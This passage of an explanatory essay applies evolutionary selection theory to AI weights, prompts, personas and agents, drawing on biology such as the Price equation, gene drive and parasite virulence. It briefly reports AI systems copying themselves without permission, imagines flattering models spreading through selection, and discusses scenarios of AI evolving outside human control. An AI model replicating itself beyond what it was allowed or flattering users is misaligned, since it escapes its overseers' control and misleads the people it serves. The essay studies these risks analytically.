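# Selection pressures on AI systems and their alignment with the human systems that sustain them

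## What selection requires and what is copied in AI systems

Selection is a change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Biologists developed the idea for organisms and their genes. Later writers applied it to languages, customs and technologies, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence, where copying is constant. A company trains a model once and runs thousands of copies. Other developers download a model, alter it and publish the altered version. Users share instructions that work, and laboratories adopt each other's methods. Some of what people copy spreads and some disappears, and luck explains only part of the difference.

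Whatever spreads depends on something larger. Cells depend on a body, a model depends on the firm that pays for its electricity, and the firm depends on its customers and the society around them. Something that multiplies because it succeeds does not necessarily benefit whatever sustains it. Cell division closes wounds, but it can also produce a tumour that kills the body. To ask whether AI systems' success benefits what sustains them, one has to know what counts as selection and what people and machines are copying.

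### Three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970), reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Differences in reproduction: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

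While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. The conditions don't specify how traits are inherited, so customs that children learn from their parents count as well as genes. They also don't require scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After ten hours, the first has doubled 30 times and the second 20 times, so if they started in equal numbers, the first now outnumbers the second by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one.

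The smallest example of selection Lewontin discusses took place in a test tube. Sol Spiegelman's group mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, then added an RNA molecule for the enzyme to copy. Copying errors produced mutants. When the tube contained a chemical that slows copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, and the enzyme did the copying in both cases.

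If one condition is missing, growth can continue without evolution. Most computer viruses multiply at different rates but have no source of mutations, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine*. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model that copies itself from a "genome" that a much larger model wrote. Its copies varied and passed on their variations, which satisfied two conditions. To look for the third, the experimenters had to build a deliberately poor replicator, because the simplest version already copied itself too well for any improvement to be visible.

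Biologists measure heredity as the slope of a line that predicts the offspring's trait from the parents' trait. Any positive slope can be enough for selection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), and perfect copying is the special case where the slope is 1. This matters for AI because people usually change what they copy. Since heredity can be partial, the conditions for selection come in degrees. Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that sorts cases from marginal to paradigmatic by criteria such as how faithful the copying is and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than accident.

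### Replicators, vehicles and memes

Genes outlast the bodies that carry them, and Richard Dawkins used this fact to draw a general distinction between replicators and vehicles. A replicator, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A vehicle is a larger thing that replicators produce, which helps them multiply by interacting with the environment. Genes are replicators and organisms are their vehicles. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word "interactor" to "vehicle", because organisms do more than carry genes.

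Dawkins's definition is too broad. In *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith relays the objection that human thumbs would qualify, since each generation's thumbs resemble those of the last. Some writers go too far the other way and describe genes as replicating themselves, though a gene needs a cell's machinery to be copied. A more useful definition for AI is that a replicator is anything that something else copies and whose own features affect how often it is copied. One can test a candidate by altering it and checking whether the alteration appears in the copies. Genes pass because a changed letter in a gene is copied too, but thumbs fail because children don't inherit a scar on a parent's thumb.

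In *Memes*, the eleventh chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) proposed that culture has its own replicators, called memes, which are units of imitation such as tunes, catch-phrases or ways of making pots. Memes compete for people's time and attention. Like successful genes, successful memes last, produce many copies and are copied accurately. Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground" about accuracy, since people change an idea nearly every time they retell it. Researchers have since largely abandoned memetics as a separate programme and absorbed parts of it into other theories of cultural evolution. Computers avoid the problem of accuracy when they copy text, because they reproduce it letter for letter. It is still unclear what counts as a single meme. Dawkins asked whether a symphony is one meme or many, and the same question remains unresolved for a long set of instructions to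 a chatbot.

Replicators also differ in how they are transmitted. Vertical transmission runs from parent to offspring, as with most animal genes. Horizontal transmission runs between other individuals, as when bacteria exchange genes or a firm copies a competitor's idea. A trait that is transmitted only vertically needs its carrier to reproduce, so if it harms the carrier, it also harms its own chances of spreading. A trait that is transmitted horizontally can spread even from a carrier that leaves no offspring. Boudry and Friederich add that horizontal transmission mixes lines of descent, and they think selection then explains less of what happens.

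### Five things that people and machines copy

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model's weights are the learned numbers, often many billions, that determine its behaviour, and copying the file of weights copies the model. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, in which a computer measures the model's errors on examples and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular task or style. A prompt is text that a user or developer gives the model at the time of use, and it changes what the model does without changing the weights. A persona is a character that a model plays consistently, and a model can play many with the same weights. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps,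 often with its own memory files, so part of what governs its behaviour lies outside the weights.

These definitions yield five candidates for the role of replicator.

| Candidate | What copies it | How it varies | What decides whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts inside a network | Training, which carries patterns of weights from one step to the next | Random starting values; adjustments during training | Whether the pattern reduces error |
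| Weights | Duplication of the file; new models that start from it | Fine-tuning; merging with other models | Test scores, cost, users' preferences, the owner's decision |
| Prompts and ideas | Users, developers, websites, agents that write to memory | Rewriting by people or models | Whether they get results or attract attention |
| Personas | Prompts and transcripts that evoke the character; training on such text | New wordings, new users, different underlying models | Users' attachment; developers' efforts to keep or remove it |
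| Developers' design practices | Publications, shared code, staff who change employers | Experiments, mistakes, new combinations | Results, cost, law, reputation |

The parts inside a network fit Lewontin's conditions least easily. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies weight patterns that reduce error and shrinks the others. But a pattern that grows stronger has not obviously reproduced. Boudry and Friederich treat things that grow without clearly reproducing, such as empires, as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, and the parts of a network may be marginal cases too.

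Weights are the clearest candidate for what is copied in AI systems, since a change to them appears in every later copy. A model can also inherit from two parents, because developers can merge models by combining their weights. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes an attempt to turn such merging into a full evolutionary system in which specialised models compete and combine.

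With agents, more and more of what persists is text. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) among the things an agent system can pass on. They cite an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. Such an agent can pass on what it has learned, which animals cannot do through their genes. In the model Lo and Zhao (2026) present in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a population whose behaviour is fixed at birth has to wait for well-adapted individuals to multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. The population no longer depends on those rare individuals when its members can learn and pass on their improvements.

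Personas are harder to define. The same character can reappear on a different model when someone pastes in a description or an old conversation, so a persona is not the same thing as any one set of weights. It may be only the text that evokes it, which would make it a kind of prompt. It may also enter a later model's weights if developers train that model on conversations in which the persona appears.

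Design practices, such as filtering training data in a certain way or rewarding answers that human raters like, spread mostly horizontally, between firms. A practice can outlive every model made with it, much as a gene outlives bodies, so a model can be seen as a vehicle for its makers' practices. The same model is a replicator when other developers copy its weights. Hull allowed that one entity can play both roles.

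### An openly released model

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. One developer fine-tunes the model on mathematics, another fine-tunes it on computer code, and a third merges the two results, which creates variation. Armstrong's *Model Evolution by Natural Selection* describes this practice on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. It counted about 79,000 text-generating models there, a good number of them merged. Differences in reproduction arise because people build the next variants from the models that do best on a benchmark (a standard test) or that they like talking to. Heredity arises because a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

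A hypothetical example shows what heredity contributes. Suppose half of the variants flatter their users and half don't. Developers build three new models from each flattering variant and one from each of the rest, and nine in ten new models match their parent in whether they flatter. The share that flatter rises to 70 percent in the next generation and 80 percent in the one after, then levels off near 86 percent. If each new model instead had a 50 percent chance of flattering regardless of its parent, the share would stay at 50 percent however unequal the copying. The share can rise without any developer wanting flattery, as long as developers start from highly rated models and flattery raises ratings.

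Lewontin's third condition requires that models that people copy often have descendants that people also copy often. Resemblance in looks or manner is not enough. A model that became popular because its publisher is famous, for example, may have descendants that nobody uses. How closely the copying rates of models and their descendants correlate in practice depends on the family trees of released models.

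### What the conditions leave open

*Evolutionary Pressures*, from researcher Dan Hendrycks's AI safety textbook, applies the same three conditions to AI development as a whole and predicts selfish systems by default. The conditions alone do not support that prediction. Spiegelman's RNA met them in a test tube, but RNA is not selfish in the ordinary sense. Dawkins explained that when biologists write that genes are trying to spread, they mean that the genes whose effects we see tend to be the ones that behaved in ways that increased their numbers. Godfrey-Smith similarly argues that some entities survived and multiplied because of a trait, and that there is no further fact about who was the "ultimate beneficiary."

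Dog breeding shows that selection need not produce harmful traits. Breeders have selected many breeds for meekness, and owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich observe that variation, heredity and unequal reproduction are all present, yet the outcome is the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders have used selection to produce fighting dogs. The result depends on what determines which variants are copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, use this to distinguish two kinds of scenario for AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In "breeder" scenarios humans set the criteria and control reproduction, whereas in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment.

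Selection can also produce harm without intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of that work, cites the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. Worrying behaviour can appear without being selected for. AI systems have already copied themselves without permission. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call this "not yet a consequence of evolution", but warn that it could open the way to the ecosystem scenario.

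### Alignment between a part and a whole

Alignment here means a match between what makes a part spread and what keeps the whole in good order. Selection is harmless when the two match and harmful when they don't. Lewontin counted both tissue repair and tumour growth as natural selection among cells. During repair, damage makes certain cells divide faster, and they slow down again when the repair is complete. In a tumour, that feedback has broken, and the fast-dividing cells crowd out the normal ones. Both kinds of cell satisfy the three conditions, but their multiplication follows the body's needs only during repair.

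Lo and Zhao's model gives the mismatch a size. A lineage grows fastest when the fraction *f* of its members that take a certain action equals the probability *p* that the action succeeds. At any other *f* its expected logarithmic growth per generation falls short by

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose the lineage now improves by generating variants of itself and keeping those that score best with an evaluator, but the evaluator uses the wrong value of *p*. Scores keep rising, and trying more variants only brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. If the true *p* is 0.5 and the evaluator's value is 0.9, a lineage fully adapted to the evaluator has a typical growth factor per generation that is only 60 percent of what it could have been. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though possibly slowly. The model is far simpler than any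 AI system, but a benchmark or a user rating could go wrong in the same way.

Writers on AI safety more often use "alignment" for a system that does what its developers or users intend. A system can meet this definition and still damage the society it depends on, for example by helping a user commit fraud. Refusing would protect that society but go against the user's intent. Boudry and Friederich give the example of armed forces that keep full control over which lethal AI systems get copied. Those systems would be thoroughly domesticated and still dangerous.

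Anyone claiming alignment in the part-and-whole sense also has to specify the whole, because a part usually belongs to several. For example, a persona that keeps a lonely user talking through the night may increase the company's revenue while harming the user.

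## How living wholes keep their parts cooperative, and how this fails

In a healthy body, few cells multiply as fast as they could. Muscle and nerve cells leave no descendants after the body dies, yet they support the egg and sperm cells that can. Genes in a genome and workers in a beehive show similar restraint. This restraint needs an explanation because a part that benefits from cooperation without contributing usually outgrows the cooperators next to it. Biologists call such a part a cheat or a defector.

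But a whole made up mostly of cheats tends to do badly against other wholes, so selection among the parts and selection among the wholes can favour opposite traits. Biologists call selection at both levels multilevel selection, and which level prevails depends on measurable quantities.

### Selection within and between groups

The standard way to add up the two effects comes from George Price, who left an engineering job at IBM at 44 to work on evolutionary genetics. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, announced a new mathematical treatment of selection, and he soon extended it to groups within a population. For groups of equal size, the equation is

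Δ*P* = [Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* Δ*p*)] / *W*

- *p* is the share of cooperators in one group, and Δ*p* is how much that share changes within the group in one generation.
- *P* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and Δ*P* is its change.
- *w* is a group's fitness, meaning the average number of offspring per member, and *W* is the average of *w* over all groups.
- Cov(*w*, *p*) is the covariance of group fitness with the share of cooperators. To find it, take each group's deviation from the average *w*, multiply it by the group's deviation from the average *p*, and average the products. It is positive if groups with more cooperators grow more.
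- E(*w* Δ*p*) is the average over groups of fitness times internal change, so changes inside fast-growing groups count for more.

Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 percent cooperators and the other with 20 percent. A cooperator leaves 0.5 + 3*p* offspring and a defector leaves 1 + 3*p*, where *p* is the fraction of cooperators in their group. Everyone leaves more offspring in a group with more cooperators, but a cooperator leaves 0.5 fewer than a defector in the same group.

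| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors at the start | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | 100 and 100 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 | |
| Offspring per defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | |
| Offspring of cooperators | 232 | 22 | 254 |
| Offspring of defectors | 68 | 128 | 196 |
| Cooperators' share afterwards | 77.3% | 14.7% | 56.4% |

Cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises from 50 to 56.4 percent in the whole population, because the group with more cooperators grew twice as much. Group fitness is 3.0 in A and 1.5 in B, with an average of 2.25. The covariance between group fitness and cooperators' share is 0.225, and dividing it by 2.25 gives a between-group term of +0.100. The average of group fitness times the change in cooperators' share within each group is −0.08, and dividing it by 2.25 gives a within-group term of −0.036. The two terms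 sum to +0.064, the rise shown in the table.

This result depends on the difference between the groups. If both had started with 50 percent cooperators, the covariance would have been zero and the cooperators' share would have fallen to 44.4 percent. The gain also doesn't last if the same two groups keep growing. Cooperators reach about 65 percent of the population in the third generation and then decline, because by then nearly everyone lives in group A, where their share keeps falling. Cooperation lasts only if new groups that differ from each other keep forming.

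*Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) describes an experiment that created this situation with two engineered strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain produced a molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in any cell it enters, and the other relied on the molecule its neighbours produced. In antibiotic, non-producers outgrew producers within mixtures of the two strains, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. When the experimenters pooled the mixtures, the producers' overall share had risen by about ten percentage points on average.

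They then tested whether chance could create the differences between groups. They diluted a culture so heavily that each of 288 wells received only a few founding cells, which gave some wells many producers and others few. After a round of growth, they pooled everything and diluted it again. Over several rounds, the producers rose from 10 percent of the population to more than 95 percent. The effect disappeared if the cultures ran out of room to grow before they were pooled, because groups with many producers and groups with few then ended up about the same size.

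Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for every population whatever happens, and it did not predict any of this. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that a team wins by scoring more goals than the opposition. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is exactly what someone learning the game needs to know, and that the equation is useful for defining selection, not for forecasting it. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, explains that the equation can't forecast on its own because it gives the new average of the trait but not the new covariance, which is needed to apply it again. In the example, the missing information is how the next groups form.

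### The dispute over group selection and kin selection

Many biologists would explain the same example without mentioning groups. In the 1960s W. D. Hamilton proposed that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the reproductive success the helper loses, *b* is the reproductive success others gain and *r* is relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more alike the interacting individuals are at the gene in question than random members of the population. It can come from common ancestry, but Price's mathematics requires only the statistical association.

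In the example, *c* is 0.5 and *b* is 3. Relatedness is the variance between groups divided by the total variance, or 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Cooperation spreads because 0.36 × 3 = 1.08, which is more than 0.5. Multiplying the net advantage of 1.08 − 0.5 = 0.58 by the total variance of 0.25, then dividing by the mean fitness of 2.25, gives 0.064, the same amount as the other method. Frank derives the same equivalence for the evolution of sex ratios, where one can attribute a surplus of daughters either to variation among groups or to relatedness among neighbours.

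Gardner takes this to show that decades of argument between supporters of kin selection and group selection were largely about nothing. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the numbers. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), van Veelen shows that one can write a valid Price-like equation for every statistical model of how traits affect fitness. All of these equations hold for every population, so an equation isn't informative just because it always holds. The classical rule is informative if costs and benefits add up, as they do in the example above, but less informative if the benefit depends on what both partners do.

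Suppose that helping costs 1 offspring and gives the partner 1, that each gains 1 more if both help, and that relatedness is 0.25. Under the version of the rule that fits this case, helping spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already help. The classical rule, if applied here, still gives the right direction of change at any moment, but its "cost" and "benefit" shift as helpers become more common and no longer describe the actual effects of helping. A commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the new framework because real cooperation rarely fits simple additive models.

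Biologists now widely accept that selection among groups occurs. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015), Gardner distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that groups are well designed for their own success, which he argues holds only where something nearly abolishes selection within groups. None of this revives the belief, common among biologists until the 1960s, that animals generally behave for the good of the species. Bodies come close to meeting Gardner's condition, for largely mechanical reasons.

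### Descent from a single cell

Most animals start life as one fertilised egg. Every cell in the body descends from it, so the cells are genetically identical apart from new mutations, and their relatedness is 1. This makes the within-group term of the Price equation zero. A gene that makes a skin cell give up reproduction can spread, because the egg and sperm cells that benefit carry the same gene.

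Mutations bring back variation as the body grows, but the next generation removes most of it. Each offspring starts from one cell, so a parent's mutation ends up in either all of the offspring's cells or none. An animal made entirely of uncooperative cells then competes with animals made of cooperative ones. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes a second safeguard, in which many animals set aside the germline, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in development. A mutation that arises later in any other tissue is not passed on to offspring.

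Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested the effect of relatedness in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. Its colonies can fuse and share their nuclei, the compartments that hold the genes. They kept eight lines of a normal strain at high density, so that the growing spores fused into a single colony, and eight lines of a mutant strain that cannot fuse. After 31 transfers to fresh medium, average spore production had fallen to about a third of its starting level in the fusing lines but had not changed significantly in the others.

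The fusing lines had evolved cheats. Two of them produced roughly 7 and 64 times fewer spores than their ancestor when grown alone, but increased relative to it when the two were mixed, mainly because they lowered the ancestor's yield. They hardly raised their own. Most lines still contained cooperative types after ten further transfers, but in one line the cheats took over. Every new generation in both treatments began as single-celled spores, so a single-celled stage gives little protection against cheats if the descendants of different cells later merge.

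When food runs out, thousands of separate cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* crawl together and build a stalk that lifts spores into the air, and the stalk cells die. In nature, the cells that gather have an average relatedness of 0.98, yet some lineages still get more than their share of places among the spores. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* reports the complete loss of the spore-bearing structure in amoebae that evolved under low relatedness.

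The more cooperation harms the cooperator, the smaller the founding group must be for cooperation to last. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* describes engineered bacteria whose cooperators destroy themselves to help the rest. With harm this severe, cooperation persisted only if groups began with fewer than about 1.5 cells on average, so many groups had a single founder.

Cancer occurs when this arrangement fails. Once cells escape the controls on their division, selection among them favours the lineages that grow and spread best. Howe and colleagues call cancer cells "short-sighted" cheats because they succeed within a body and then die with it. Each tumour has to start again from healthy tissue, so cancers cannot accumulate complex adaptations over many generations, whereas defences against cancer can because their genes pass through the germline.

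A few cancers have escaped this limit. Their living cells pass from one animal to another, so the lineage can outlive its host. Such tumours occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some clams. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes them as new evolving populations that arose from the tissues of their hosts. They accumulate mutations and undergo selection over many generations, and some have adaptations that evade the host's defences.

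Many animals, including some flatworms, sea stars and anemones, can reproduce without a single-cell stage. They split or bud, so the new individual starts from thousands of cells. One flatworm strain has reproduced only this way in laboratories for decades. Howe and colleagues report that these worms seem to function as well as their sexual relatives, although asexual populations carry more variation in their mitochondria. Biologists don't yet know what restrains cheating cells in such animals, or whether decades are long enough for the damage to show.

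### Fair meiosis

Even in a body of identical cells, the genes within each cell can conflict. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, gives each egg or sperm one of the two. *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel's law?* (Zanders, 2022) explains Mendel's law of segregation, under which each copy has an even chance of being the one passed on. A copy that can't change those odds can become more common only by helping the organism leave more offspring, which benefits nearly every other gene too.

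Some genes break the rule that each of a parent's two copies has an equal chance of being passed on. Geneticists call this drive, and it can spread a gene that harms its carrier. The best-studied case in fruit flies is *Segregation Distorter*, a group of linked genes that kills sperm carrying the rival chromosome. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) reports crosses in which males with one copy passed it to essentially all their offspring when the rest of the genome did not suppress it. Despite this advantage, fewer than one in ten chromosomes carry it in any natural population.

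In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh offered an explanation for why such genes rarely wreck the organism. A gene that gains at the organism's expense harms almost all the other genes, and any mutation elsewhere that disables it will tend to spread. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority outvotes a small cabal. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned the comparison into a model. A distorting gene changes some trait of the organism and thereby gets into a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of the offspring instead of one half. The change costs the organism a fraction *c* of its offspring. The gene spreads if

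*t*(1 − *c*) > *c*.

For example, a gene that reaches 75 percent of offspring (*t* = 0.5) can spread through the entire population even if every carrier has 20 percent fewer offspring, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 exceeds 0.2. A suppressor of that gene spreads if suppression reduces the organism's fitness less than the distortion does. Selection therefore favours suppressors of strong distorters, while weak distorters go unsuppressed but do little damage. Selection among distorters also favours stronger distortion up to a point, which makes suppression more likely.

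The conclusion relies on suppressors that do little harm to the organism and arise often enough. In simulations where distorters and suppressors kept appearing across the genome, the majority still usually prevailed, regardless of genome size. The model leaves out genes like *Segregation Distorter*, which gain by disabling rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the fly, but the fly data suggest that something similar happens with these genes. Chang and colleagues found suppressors in over half of 90 strains from North Carolina. In their crosses, males with one strong suppressor had about 225 offspring each, compared with 104 for males without it. But suppressors are also common in a Texas population that lacks the distorter, so they may not all have spread in response to it.

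Suppression of driving genes doesn't always succeed. *Ancient gene drives* discusses some that have stayed at stable frequencies in natural populations, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Policing

Suppressor genes are one form of policing, in which some parts of a whole restrain others. A more visible form occurs among honeybee workers, which cannot mate but can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Other workers usually eat those eggs.

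Honeybee workers remove each other's eggs because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. If the queen has mated with *n* males, the worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.125 + 0.25/*n*. With one mate this is 0.375, so the worker's genes would spread more if her sisters' eggs survived. With more than two mates it falls below 0.25, so her genes spread more if those eggs are removed. Honeybee queens typically mate with ten or more males. Policing can therefore sustain cooperation in groups whose members are less closely related, provided that each member gains from restraining the others.

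Mammals also police their cells. Damaged cells can trigger their own death, and the immune system destroys many abnormal ones. These defences use energy that could go to growth or reproduction, so selection does not perfect them, and cancers tend to arise where they are weakest. Bees have an equivalent of transmissible cancer. Workers from one lineage of the Cape honeybee in South Africa lay eggs that other workers fail to remove. The eggs develop into females without fertilisation, and the lineage has spread between colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and destroyed many of them.

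Policing is unnecessary if cheating harms the cheater. If one gene controls both a cooperative trait and something the cell needs for itself, a mutation that switches off cooperation also damages the mutant. *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* presents a model predicting that such links are especially likely to evolve in multicellular organisms, because cheats have many chances to appear over their long series of cell divisions.

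### Inheritance through the host

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They keep a few dozen genes separate from those in the nucleus. In most animals they pass only from mother to offspring, inside the egg (vertical transmission), and rarely enter another family line. A mitochondrion that reduces its host's fertility by 10 percent therefore shrinks the line of hosts that carries it by 10 percent per generation relative to others.

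The same reasoning applies to selfish genes. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, these genes generally need sex and outbreeding to spread, because both move them into new lineages. In an asexual lineage, a harmful element stays in that lineage and disappears when lineages without it outcompete it.

The alignment is incomplete partly because each cell contains many mitochondria, which compete with each other. In yeast, some mutant mitochondria have lost the genes for respiration but replicate so readily that they displace the normal ones, and the resulting cells grow slowly. Selection within cells favours these mutants even though selection among cells removes them, as with the cooperators and defectors above.

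The other reason is that sons don't pass on mitochondria. A mitochondrial mutation that benefits daughters can therefore spread even if it severely harms sons. In many flowering plants, which normally make both pollen and seeds, mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen. The plant can then put the resources it saves into seeds, which carry its mitochondria. Nuclear genes are passed on through both pollen and seeds, so the loss of pollen reduces their transmission, and many species have evolved nuclear genes that restore it. Inheritance through the host thus aligns a part only with the kinds of offspring that pass it on.

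### The trade-off between virulence and transmission

Parasites that spread from host to host do not depend on the host's reproduction at all. Biologists long assumed that they would still evolve to be harmless, since a parasite that kills its host loses its home. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the ecologists Roy Anderson and Robert May showed why this need not happen. They used the number *R*₀, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population of susceptible hosts:

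*R*₀ = *βS* / (*μ* + *γ* + *α*)

Here *β* is the transmission rate, *S* is the number of susceptible hosts, *μ* is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, *γ* is the rate at which they recover, and *α* is virulence, the extra death rate that the parasite causes. The top of the fraction is the number of new infections per day. An infection ends at the rate *μ* + *γ* + *α*, so it lasts 1/(*μ* + *γ* + *α*) days on average. Multiplying the two gives the total number of new infections.

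If virulence had no benefit to the parasite, the best value would be zero. But a parasite that multiplies faster often produces more infectious particles and also does more damage. Suppose transmission rises with the square root of virulence, so that *β* = *k*√*α* for some constant *k*. Each further increase in virulence then yields a smaller gain in transmission. Setting the derivative of *R*₀ with respect to *α* to zero gives

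(*μ* + *γ* + *α*) / (2√*α*) = √*α*, and hence *α* = *μ* + *γ*.

The parasite's *R*₀ is highest when its virulence equals the rate at which hosts die from other causes plus the rate at which they recover. If those two rates add up to 0.1 per day, the best virulence is 0.1 per day, and a parasite four times milder or harsher causes 20 percent fewer infections.

At this optimum, *α* makes up half of the total rate at which infections end, so half of all infected hosts die of the infection. This result depends heavily on the assumed square root. If transmission instead rises with *α* to the power *x*, for *x* between 0 and 1, a fraction *x* of infected hosts die of the infection at the optimal virulence. If *x* is 1 or more, higher virulence always benefits the parasite. The formula also implies that parasites should evolve to be more harmful where their hosts die sooner of other causes, because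 a parasite gains little by preserving a host that will soon die anyway.

The classic evidence for an intermediate optimum is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 percent of infected rabbits. Within a few years, the most common strains were ones that let rabbits live longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. Most of these strains still killed more than half the rabbits they infected. Rabbits also became more resistant over the same period, but the model leaves this out because it assumes that hosts don't change.

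The model also assumes one strain per host. If two strains share a host, the harsher one uses up the resource that the milder one preserves, so selection within the host favours the harsher strain. Maximising *R*₀ is the right criterion only once a disease has settled in a population. Early in an epidemic, when susceptible hosts are plentiful, spreading quickly matters more than making each infection last, so harsher strains can do better for a time.

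Some of the harm parasites cause never benefits them. Poliovirus spreads mainly from the gut, so when it invades the nervous system, it can paralyse or kill the patient without helping the virus spread. Howe and colleagues compare cancer cells with mutant viruses that flourish inside a host but cannot leave it. A trade-off model cannot explain such damage, because the lineages that cause it never reach another host.

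### Major transitions in evolution

Over the history of life, things that once reproduced separately have repeatedly become parts of something that reproduces as a unit. Genes joined into chromosomes, one microbe began living inside another and became the mitochondrion, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry named these events major evolutionary transitions in the 1990s.

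*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) uses the usual distinction between fraternal and egalitarian transitions. In a fraternal transition the parts are relatives, such as the cells of an animal, so most of them can give up reproduction and still pass on their genes through the others. At first, though, the group has no way to reproduce as a group. An egalitarian transition unites unrelated partners, such as the two microbes that became the complex cell. Neither partner's genes benefit if it gives up reproduction for the other, so both have to keep reproducing, and they have to come to be passed on together.

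Multicellularity has evolved at least 25 times, but usually in a loose form in which cells can still live alone. The complex form, with several types of sterile cell, has evolved only in groups that grow by cell division, not in those that form when separate cells gather. This fits the fungus and amoeba experiments, though the number of independent cases is small.

In a completed transition, the meaning of fitness changes. In the two-group example, a group's fitness was its members' average number of offspring. *The role of the ecological scaffold* contrasts this with a second sense, in which a group's fitness is its success in producing new groups. A honeybee colony has this second kind of fitness because it sends out swarms that found new colonies. But group reproduction is a complicated trait, and it cannot have originated through selection among groups, because that selection requires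 groups that already reproduce.

Rainey proposes that the environment can supply the separation and the means of reproduction that the groups lack. He imagines a pond in which bacteria form a mat around each reed. Each mat eventually sinks, and cells from a surviving mat colonise the empty reed. The spacing of the reeds keeps the mats distinct, and recolonisation works as a crude form of reproduction. Mats whose cells grow more slowly but hold together longer then tend to replace the others, even though no cell has evolved to live in a group.

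Rainey also reports an experiment with communities of red and green fluorescent bacteria, in which green cells grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose survivors at random, green cells had taken over every community after 35 cycles. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, the mix persisted. Selection among communities had overridden selection among cells, but only because the experimenters imposed it. He expects that with more time the bacteria would evolve interactions that keep the balance without outside help, which would make the community an individual in its own right.

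To apply any of this to AI systems, we would need to establish what the whole is, whether the things being copied can spread only if the whole succeeds, how much they vary within it, and what restrains those that spread in ways that harm it.

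## Whether training is selection among the parts of a model

A neural network in training is the smallest AI system to which one could apply these ideas. Its parts would be circuits, groups of weights that carry out one step of a computation, such as recognising a name or adding two digits. Some circuits grow stronger during training and others weaken. If that process were Darwinian, a model could contain the equivalent of a driving gene, a circuit that spreads while making the whole model work worse.

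The comparison has some mathematics behind it, because the standard equation for selection also describes several kinds of learning.

### An equation that selection shares with learning

Suppose a population contains several variants. Variant *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of the population and has fitness *f*ᵢ, its average number of offspring. Its share in the next generation is

*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*f*ⱼ

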